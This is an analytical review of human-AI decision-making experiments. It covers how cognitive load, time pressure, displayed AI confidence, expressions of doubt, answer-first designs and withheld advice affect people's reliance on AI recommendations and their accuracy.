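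The score falls even though this person is just as willing to switch as before. The odds of resisting wrong advice fall by about half in this example, compared with about nine-tenths in the experiment. The scoring could explain the whole result only if people's first answers in such disagreements were right about a tenth as often on high-workload images as on low-workload ones. So there was probably a real drop, but a smaller one than the published figure implies.

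On the hard images, people's final answers at high workload were less accurate than the AI's, so they would also have done better by accepting every recommendation. They followed too much wrong advice and rejected too much right advice.

Zhang and colleagues measured workload before the advice appeared, so the load came from a confusing image, not from low AI confidence. The screen did not show the AI's confidence. The experiment therefore shows how people treat advice when they are already struggling, whereas Cau and Spano's hypothesis is about advice that makes them struggle. The experiment does show that a heavy load does not guarantee that people will judge the advice well, even after they have had to answer for themselves.

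Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern without brain recordings. They gave 258 people trip-planning tasks that varied in complexity and uncertainty. People relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, when the tasks were complex and uncertain. Their trust in the AI did not change, so they seem to have relied on it more because they needed help.

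### Does time pressure have the same effect?

Researchers often use time pressure to put people under strain, but the evidence that it makes people rely more on external tools is less consistent than *Offloading Score* (2026) suggests. The paper refers to "robust evidence" for this effect and uses it to check a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to people with one hour for a programming task than to people with four.

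Some of the clearest support comes from Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI's accuracy was 70%, with half marks for a medicine that would work but wasn't the best. In the second of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw timers that urged them to finish each puzzle within a minute. The table gives the results for those who worked without AI and those who saw the puzzle and the advice together:

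| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with AI | 77% | 74% |
| Time per puzzle with AI | 76 s | 41 s |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% |

Overreliance rose significantly when people had to hurry, but they were also much worse at solving the puzzles alone, so the AI's advice was more valuable to them. By following it more often, they nearly halved their time and lost only three points of accuracy. This looks more like a reasonable trade-off than a failure of judgement.

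In the first experiment, 159 people worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. Overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. After working with timers, people kept up much the same pace without them. They may have learned a quick way of working and stuck to it. If load has a similar after-effect, researchers who alternate low and high AI confidence could also underestimate the effect of low confidence.

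In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), experts too relied significantly more on AI under time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. Wrong advice led them to abandon a good estimate about 7% of the time. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

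Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on the AI to reduce the load created by the time limit. They also point out that people relied on automation more under time pressure in one earlier experiment and less in another.

The results may conflict partly because studies differ in whether people see the AI's advice before or after they first answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

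People in a hurry may settle for whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's if the advice comes with the case and their own if they answered first. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since overreliance also rose among people who answered first, from 36% to 44%, but those people were short of time at both stages.

A loan officer who finds low-confidence recommendations taxing might also take the easiest option. In a one-stage procedure, that is to accept the AI's recommendation. In a two-stage procedure, where the officer answers before seeing the recommendation, it is to keep the first answer, which a researcher could easily mistake for independent reasoning.

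### What can a rise in load mean?

A low AI confidence figure and a confusing application can both make a decision feel harder. The low figure makes reasoning more attractive because the AI seems less likely to be right, whereas a confusing application makes deferring more attractive because the officer is less likely to be right and reasoning takes more effort.

Suppose Elena, the experienced officer, has the same mental load on two applications, rating both 6 out of 7 for difficulty, but reasons her way to an answer on only the first. That application was straightforward, but the AI was only 60% confident, so she compared the applicant's income with the repayments and reached her own decision. The second had a complicated credit history, and the AI was 90% confident. She tried to make sense of the history for a minute, then gave up and followed the AI's recommendation.

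This may be why the experiments seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw hard images with no sign that the AI was less reliable on them. Their own chance of being right fell, but as far as they knew, the AI's stayed at 80%. Cau and Spano's participants saw the AI's confidence fall, perhaps on applications that were also harder, and they followed its advice less often even though their load was higher. How people respond to a higher load seems to depend on its cause, which a load rating doesn't measure.

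Spending longer on a decision isn't a reliable sign of independence either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how stakes affect reliance, participants with more at stake deliberated longer. But they also tended to follow wrong advice more often, though the difference was not significant. Across the experiment, people who took longer rejected more advice, both wrong and right, as in the vehicle experiment.

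The effects of load may also build up. *When Do Decision-Makers Rely on AI?* argues that research has studied reliance in single decisions and neglected how tiring a series of them is. Low AI confidence could therefore make a careful officer like Clara reason more at first and defer to the AI more later.

To find out which response low confidence produces, researchers would have to vary case difficulty and the AI's displayed confidence separately, and record load on every decision. Yunshu Cao's *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, a trial registered in August 2026, will do part of this. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States. Each will complete eight reasoning and decision-making tasks with an AI's recommendation. A schedule generated in advance will determine whether each task is easy or difficult and whether the recommendation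 is right or wrong.

This design can show whether advice sways people more when a task is hard. Suppose people get 90% of easy tasks right when the advice is correct and 75% when it is wrong, a gap of 15 points. If the figures for hard tasks are 75% and 35%, the gap is 40 points, which means the advice influences people much more on hard tasks.

Despite the title, the registration lists no measure of load. The outcomes are accuracy and people's confidence in their own answers, and task difficulty is used as a proxy for cognitive demand. The registration also doesn't mention displaying the AI's confidence. The trial could therefore show that people defer more on hard tasks, but not whether displaying low AI confidence would stop them. It is due to end in February 2027, and the registry has no results yet.

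## Do people decide better when the AI shows doubt?

A loan officer who sees "accept, confidence: 38%" may think harder about the application and still decide no better. Extra thought helps most on applications where the AI is wrong. If the AI is just as likely to be wrong when its confidence is high as when it is low, the officer will spend time checking correct recommendations and accept some wrong ones unchecked.

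### Two AIs with the same accuracy

Suppose Elena, the experienced officer who is right 80% of the time on her own, tries two AIs. Each is perfectly calibrated and right on 70 applications out of 100. She follows the AI when it is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise reads the file and decides for herself.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence displayed | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 |
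| Right recommendations | 70 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Files Elena reads | 100 | 50 |
| Elena's right decisions | 80 | 45 + 40 = 85 |

With System B, she makes five more correct decisions and reads half as many files. Felix, the new officer who is right 55% of the time, gains less from it. He should follow System A every time, which would get him 70 correct decisions, while System B would get him 72 or 73.

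Now suppose System B's figures are uninformative, so that 35 of the 50 recommendations in each group are right. If Elena still trusts the figures, she gets 35 + 40 = 75 right, which is worse than ignoring the AI. If the figures are backwards, and only 25 of the recommendations marked 90% are right, she gets 25 + 40 = 65. She reads 50 files just as carefully in each case, so measuring her effort would not show the difference.

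Li and Steyvers tested the effect of metacognitive sensitivity on 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, chose the most common of four colours, and then saw an AI's answer and confidence before choosing again. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds. Each participant worked with one of five AIs:

| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive sensitivity | People right before advice | People right after advice | Predicted |
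|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The predictions come from putting *h* = 0.55 into Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user who is equally sure of every answer:

final accuracy = *h* × [*a* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

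Here *h* is the person's accuracy alone, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *d* is the gap between the AI's typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. The ideal user follows the AI only when its confidence is above a certain level. Φ(*r*) is the share of right recommendations below that level, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of wrong ones. The first part of the formula counts the right answers people give for themselves, and the second counts the right advice they follow. The value of *r* is [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)]/*d* − *d*/2, where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

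Participants came within a few points of these predictions. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, but it helped them significantly more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time.

This improvement came from people choosing better between their own answer and the AI's, and it did not require further reasoning about the dots. The animation lasted only three seconds, so people could hardly go back to the evidence once they had seen the advice. An AI's doubt can therefore improve decisions without prompting independent reasoning.

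### Logic puzzles with confident mistakes

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence (high, moderate or slight). The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right on about 26%.

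The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the eight puzzles with calibrated advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On the seven with miscalibrated advice (right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence), accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval reached zero. The advice on the other five puzzles had medium confidence.

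This is good evidence that people act on displayed confidence. Everyone worked with the same AI, and the researchers sorted its recommendations by whether its confidence matched the correctness of its answer, so the study doesn't compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Someone who followed all the high-confidence advice and ignored the rest would do better on the calibrated puzzles without thinking about any of them.

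Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings depended much more on whether confidence was high or low (2.48 against 1.87). The calibrated advice could have rated higher just because it included slightly more high-confidence recommendations.

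Low AI confidence helped people resist some wrong advice, but it also made them reject correct advice. People who started with the right answer were less likely to abandon it when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with low confidence. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched more often than not if its confidence was high, but usually kept their answer if its confidence was low. If participants were as inaccurate as those in the pilot, they had many more chances to reject correct advice than to resist wrong advice.

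All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice for each, so some of the 18-point difference between the two groups of puzzles may come from the puzzles themselves.

### Can people correct for bad confidence figures?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, did compare whole AIs. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs, choosing among three options before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence differed between three groups:

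| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost around 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the problem.

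In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, so their decisions did not improve significantly.

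In principle, someone who knows that the figures are ten points too high can subtract ten. Participants instead trusted the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed. Because they received the explanation and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which one lowered their trust.

People can learn to correct the figures if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among some dots. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants saw whether they were right after each of 50 rounds:

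| AI's confidence | Right in rounds 1–10 | Right in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Even when the AI was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, most people learned to treat low confidence as a good sign, but 44% did not. The researchers had made learning easy by separating the confidence figures for right and wrong answers so widely that an ideal observer could tell which answers were right 97% of the time. Learning would be much harder for a loan officer, who may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

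Perfect calibration isn't always best for decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people became more accurate when the AI seemed more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence can offset a tendency to give good advice too little weight, but it would harm people who already follow too much advice, as happened with the city photographs.

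### Is doubt useful from a poor AI?

In an experiment with distorted images, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues varied the quality of the AI and whether it displayed its confidence. Some participants saw only the AI's best answer. Others saw all 16 possible answers, with darker shading for those the AI was more confident in.

The display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was better than the average person, and lowered them by 23% when the AI was worse. It made no significant difference when the AI was about as good as people.

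The display also lowered the odds of people changing their first answer by 30% with the best AI, but raised those odds by 56% with the worst. People became more independent of the best AI, which they had most reason to follow, yet their accuracy still improved. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the display helped people decide when to keep an answer they felt sure of.

The researchers suspect that the least accurate AI's confidence misled people because that AI was also the worst calibrated, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration. The shading also showed the AI's second and third choices. Someone who had answered "cat" could see that the AI rated "cat" almost as likely as "dog", which is more informative than a low confidence figure beside "dog".

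### Does it help when a chatbot says "I'm not sure"?

Chatbots can express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions and linked to its sources. Everyone could also search the web. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A second group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

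The AI was wrong half the time, and people who used it without seeing any expression of doubt were right on 63.9% of questions, compared with 74.2% for people who had no AI. First-person phrases of doubt mostly undid this harm, with accuracy significantly higher at 72.8%. Accuracy with impersonal phrases was 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People without AI were also faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1.

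Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would include a doubtful phrase, whether or not the answer was right. Their design therefore separates the effect of doubt from the effect of case difficulty better than the loan experiment did. It also avoids a problem in the vehicle experiment, where advice with the lower confidence label was wrong more often.

The table compares the group that saw first-person doubt with the group that saw none. The last two rows are rough calculations from the acceptance and rejection rates, which come from an exploratory analysis.

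| | Group that never saw doubt | First-person group: answers without doubt | First-person group: answers with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported doing their own web search | 19% | 23% | 34% |
| Time per question | 2.13 min | 2.00 min | 2.19 min |
| Accepted right answers | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 33% | 44% | 52% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.82 | −0.79 | −0.59 |

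Doubtful phrases led people to search significantly more on their own. This is some of the best evidence that an AI's doubt can lead people to look for information elsewhere. The increase in time was significant only with impersonal phrases (from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes), not with first-person ones. People did not click the AI's own links more often.

But within the first-person group, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not the AI expressed doubt. As in the vehicle experiment, doubt mainly made them less inclined to accept the answer. With impersonal phrases, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the AI expressed doubt (sensitivity 0.91) than when it didn't (1.18).

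The larger difference is between the groups. People who saw some doubtful answers also seem to have judged the AI's other answers better than people who saw none. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" made them more careful with everything the chatbot told them. If so, comparing doubtful and confident cases in the same people, as Cau and Spano did, misses part of the effect.

### Do newer chatbot studies find more checking?

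Later studies disagree about whether doubt leads people to check other sources. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. But only six people took part, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. The published rates imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they adopted nearly all the answers with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart.

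*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which found that showing doubt could reduce checking. The researchers gave 192 people eight medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

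| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

*Significantly different from the group that saw no uncertainty.

No form of uncertainty information significantly changed how accurate people were or how long they took. People who saw a score for each step clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no scores. They also felt less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that showing a score for each step led people to rely less on independent fact-checking and more on the AI and its uncertainty scores.

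The step-by-step display arranged the answer as a diagram of arguments for and against a central claim. People may have checked less because the arguments already seemed worked out, rather than because the display showed doubt. The main analyses also compare the displays with one another, not the AI's doubtful answers with its confident ones. People could still check more when the AI is unsure, as Kim and colleagues found, even if the display reduces checking overall.

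*U-Lens* (2026) points out that people reading a long answer must also decide which uncertain parts deserve attention and how these relate to the task. Someone who sees a dozen words shaded as uncertain may spend effort on the shading and never get to the evidence.

The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" produced less reliance (52%) than "I would answer it's" (68%), even though the second phrase doesn't mention certainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), choosing words to match the model's actual confidence brought people's confidence in its answers closer to its real accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong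 ones.

Giving people something specific to examine may work better than a general warning. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people checked 40 factual claims with eight styles of AI advice. Gains in accuracy were among the largest when the advice led people through the reasoning step by step. Accuracy improved modestly even after advice containing deliberate absurdities, which were meant to arouse distrust. But each style always appeared with the same five claims, so the claims may account for some of the differences between styles.

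### The user's confidence in the AI

The confidence an AI displays is different from the confidence a user has in it. An officer can see that the software is only 38% confident in an answer and still believe that it is almost always right. Surveys about AI and critical thinking concern the user's confidence. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which people with more confidence in generative AI tended to think less critically. It also cites Gerlich, who linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, especially among younger people.

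These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's confidence in an AI would make them think more. People who check answers carefully may lose confidence because they find more mistakes. An easy task could also make people trust the AI more and give them less to think about.

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the connection. Doubtful first-person phrases lowered people's confidence in the AI's answer from 3.88 to 3.44 out of 5 and made them search more. But in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the people who checked least had about the same confidence in the AI's answers as those who saw no uncertainty information. People can evidently check more or less without much change in their confidence in the AI.

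People's confidence can be misleading as well. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence in their own answers to visual puzzles from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without making those answers more accurate.

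Eleftheriou and colleagues found a similar mismatch when 85 participants studied a concept and solved a logic puzzle with different chatbots. Those who used a standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. A chatbot that explained the material in the voice of the student's future self took more mental effort to use, and its users judged their own understanding most accurately. Participants learned the most with a third chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers.

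## Does answering first or withholding advice work better than showing low confidence?

Some designs leave people less choice about whether to think than a low confidence figure does. The software can prompt a loan officer to make a decision before it shows a recommendation, or it can show no recommendation on some applications, which researchers call abstention. If low confidence improves decisions by making people think, these designs should improve them more reliably, though they may require more effort.

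### Waiting, clicking or answering first

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, participants chose which ingredient to remove, ideally the one with the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. They made each choice from a list of about ten. For 75% of the meals, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove.

Each participant worked with two designs, one after the other. In the two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and one of them added a line giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The three cognitive forcing designs were the 30-second wait, the click to see the suggestion and answering first. Some people also worked without AI. The researchers pooled the results of the two ordinary designs, and did the same for the three forcing designs:

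| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient (all questions) | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

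Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when its advice was right, people answered about 72% of questions correctly in the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the questions where the AI was wrong, because the AI was right three times as often.

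Even so, forcing seems to have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, as well as making them more suspicious of it. By the formulas used for the vehicle experiment, these rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.2 for the ordinary designs and 0.5 for forcing. People also leaned less towards accepting advice under forcing (*c* went from about −0.5 to −0.2). In the vehicle experiment, the lower confidence label changed this leaning but barely changed sensitivity. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and these rates come from pooled averages.

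The experiment provides less evidence about the confidence line itself. Buçinca and colleagues give no separate figures for it, and report no significant differences between the two ordinary designs or among the three forcing designs. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the confidence line. They established that forcing reduced overreliance more than a mixture of plain advice and occasional warnings did.

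Forcing did not make the task feel harder. People may have thought more without finding it difficult, or many may have spent the 30 seconds waiting rather than thinking. Across the experiment, people who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. This may be because some people relied on the AI and found the task easy, while others worked more of it out for themselves.

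### Does forcing only help people who like thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues worried that it might. They split participants at the median score for need for cognition and analysed each half separately. Each pair of figures in the table gives the ordinary designs first and forcing second.

| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 50% → 37% | 77% → 57%* |
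| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 9% → 26%* | 8% → 29%* |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 3% → 6% | 2% → 11%* |
| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.27 → 2.96 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.73 → 3.86 | 3.75 → 3.44* |

*Statistically significant change.

The conclusion that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition rests on thin evidence. When participants were split in half by need for cognition, the two halves gained nearly the same amount on the choice of which ingredient to remove (17 and 21 points). A gap appears only when people also had to find the best replacement. Even there, the change was significant in one group but not in the other, which does not prove that the groups differ.

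Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking followed wrong advice more often in the ordinary designs than the other half of participants did (77% against 50%). They were no worse at finding the right answer, because the other half more often rejected the AI's wrong suggestion and then made a mistake of their own. People who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they would rather decide for themselves when to think.

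People with a low need for cognition found the task harder overall (3.10 against 2.62), but need for cognition made no significant difference to mental load in the loan experiment.

### Asking first only when the person is likelier to be right

Making people answer first on every case wastes effort on those where the AI does better. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built an interface that asks for the person's answer first only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Participants used five details, such as age and occupation, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 70% of cases, and its confidence was well calibrated.

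The difficult part is estimating a person's chance of being right on a case they have not seen. Everyone first judged 20 cases alone. The software fitted a set of if-then rules to their answers, and participants corrected any rules that didn't match how they thought. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar cases with known incomes, used the rules to predict how the participant would have judged them, and calculated:

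estimated chance = average over the ten cases of [*w* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

The distance measures how different a similar case is from the new one. An identical case has a distance of 0 and counts in full, while a very different one counts as little more than a coin toss. Suppose all ten cases are at a distance of 2, so *w* is 0.5, and the rules give the right answer on eight of them. Each of those eight contributes 0.75 and each of the other two 0.25, so the estimate is 0.65, or 65%. If the AI's confidence is 60%, the interface asks the person to answer first. If it is 80%, the recommendation appears immediately.

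These estimates are far from exact. In a test with 30 people, they had a correlation of 0.48 with people's actual accuracy.

In the main experiment, 289 people judged 20 more cases in one of five ways:

| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation, with the AI's and the person's chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Own answer first when the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
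| Recommendation withheld when the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing the three approaches directly. Answering first did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). Withholding the recommendation also did better, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.078). Both designs significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice.

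But the comparison favours the new designs, because they used an estimate of the person's own accuracy and the confidence display did not. People who saw their own and the AI's chances of being right side by side came within a point of those who sometimes had to answer first, although nothing required them to think. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing who was more likely to be right, rather than from answering first. A group that answered first on randomly chosen cases would have helped to separate the two effects.

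When the AI's confidence was below 70% and its answer was wrong, people did much better without the recommendation than with the recommendation and the confidence figure. But they did worse without it when the answer was right, as it was in 6 of the 10 low-confidence cases. Ma and colleagues suspect that participants got used to working without recommendations and then made too little use of them when they did appear.

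Participants' comments suggest that both designs led many of them to think for themselves. Of the 56 people who sometimes answered first, 30 described putting more thought into those cases. One of them added that when the AI's recommendation came first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment." Of the 56 who sometimes got no recommendation, 35 described thinking independently. Ratings of mental demand tended to be highest among people who sometimes answered first, but they did not differ significantly between the designs.

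### Does it matter what people have to think about?

A designer can also show people the AI's work first and then make them question it. In an experiment on AI-assisted writing, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

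Reported cognitive load did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39). None of the forcing groups accepted flawed work significantly less often than the group that clicked "Proceed". The only significant difference in overreliance was that people asked to look for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those asked to imagine a step failing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, probably shows that looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of misjudging the AI's work, compared with clicking "Proceed" (p = 0.002). If so, this design worked better than the simpler comparison suggests. The analysis as reported shows a reduction in the odds of a correct judgement, but the statistical model probably predicted incorrect judgements instead. I think this because the reported results also reverse the order of the other groups, and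 make tasks with errors look easier to judge than those without, when the raw results show the opposite.

The experiment may also understate the effect of forcing, because everyone already had a reason to read carefully. Even the people who just clicked "Proceed" had to rate whether the work was ready and write feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. In interviews with another 12 people, some found the question about a failing step tiring or disruptive, and one called it "more mental work than I expected".

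### When the AI gives no advice

Withholding a recommendation prevents people from deferring to it, but they may still not examine the evidence closely. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested software that offered evidence for and against each answer without recommending one. Participants estimated how likely four people were to have above-median incomes, and in one version they could choose when to see the evidence. Their decisions did not improve significantly, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz contrasts this with an experiment by Le and colleagues, in which a similar approach improved decisions about house prices without making them slower.

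Wolczynski and colleagues studied an AI that advises on some decisions and not on others. They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get. For each one, people answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. On two of the first six decisions, 242 of them saw the response "No advice available." The other 213 received advice every time. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended answer.

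The results depended on how expert people believed they were. The researchers measured this with three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment", and classed the 115 people with the highest scores as experts. On the first two decisions, before any advice, these people chose a good answer about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for everyone else. They differed much more in confidence, which they rated at about 75 out of 100, while everyone else rated theirs at 56.

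| | Self-rated experts: always advised | Self-rated experts: advice sometimes withheld | Others: always advised | Others: advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of using the AI (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Switched to the AI's answer, decisions 7–8 | 38% | 53% | 73% | 68% |
| Good final answers, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Good final answers, decisions 7–8 | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

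The effects of withholding advice on both burden and acceptance differed significantly between the two groups. The fall from 73% to 68% among the others was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to missing advice, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

Among self-rated experts, withholding some advice may have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it caused a rise. When their first answers were poor, so that switching would help, those who always received advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who had some advice withheld went from 61% to 67%. The samples are small, and the decline in the first group was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

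The AI's advice was always good in this experiment, so withholding it led to fewer good decisions overall. Judging from the rates in the table, self-rated experts made about 5.0 good decisions out of the last six whether or not the AI sometimes withheld advice. The others made about 5.1 when it did and 5.5 when it didn't. The drop would be smaller with a real system that withheld mainly bad advice.

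It would also be closer to Cau and Spano's question. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random and told participants that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable. Someone who saw "No advice available" had little reason to conclude that the AI was unsure, and could equally have thought that the decision was easy enough to make alone.

### Did a lighter burden make people more receptive?

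Wolczynski and colleagues argue that having less advice to process made self-rated experts more willing to accept it. They estimate that this raised acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 6.2. Acceptance among these experts rose by 15 points in total, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

They nevertheless say that burden accounts for the effect, partly because withholding advice had almost no direct effect on acceptance once their model included burden. But the model estimated a single direct effect for all participants, whose overall acceptance was about 64% in both versions because the rise among self-rated experts and the fall among the others cancelled out. The direct effect would therefore have been close to zero even if burden had no influence on acceptance.

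Another weakness is that participants answered the burden questions only once, after the last decision, so resisting the advice may have led some of them to report a higher burden.

The lighter burden may have come from facing fewer disagreements rather than from receiving less advice. On two of the first six decisions, the always-advised group received a recommendation for the other good option, even if their first answer was already good. Across those six decisions, the advice differed from their first answer about three times, compared with once for people who had some advice withheld. An expert who has just given a good answer may find it tiring to be told to choose something else. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who faced more disagreements accepted less advice later, but they didn't test whether those experts felt more burdened.

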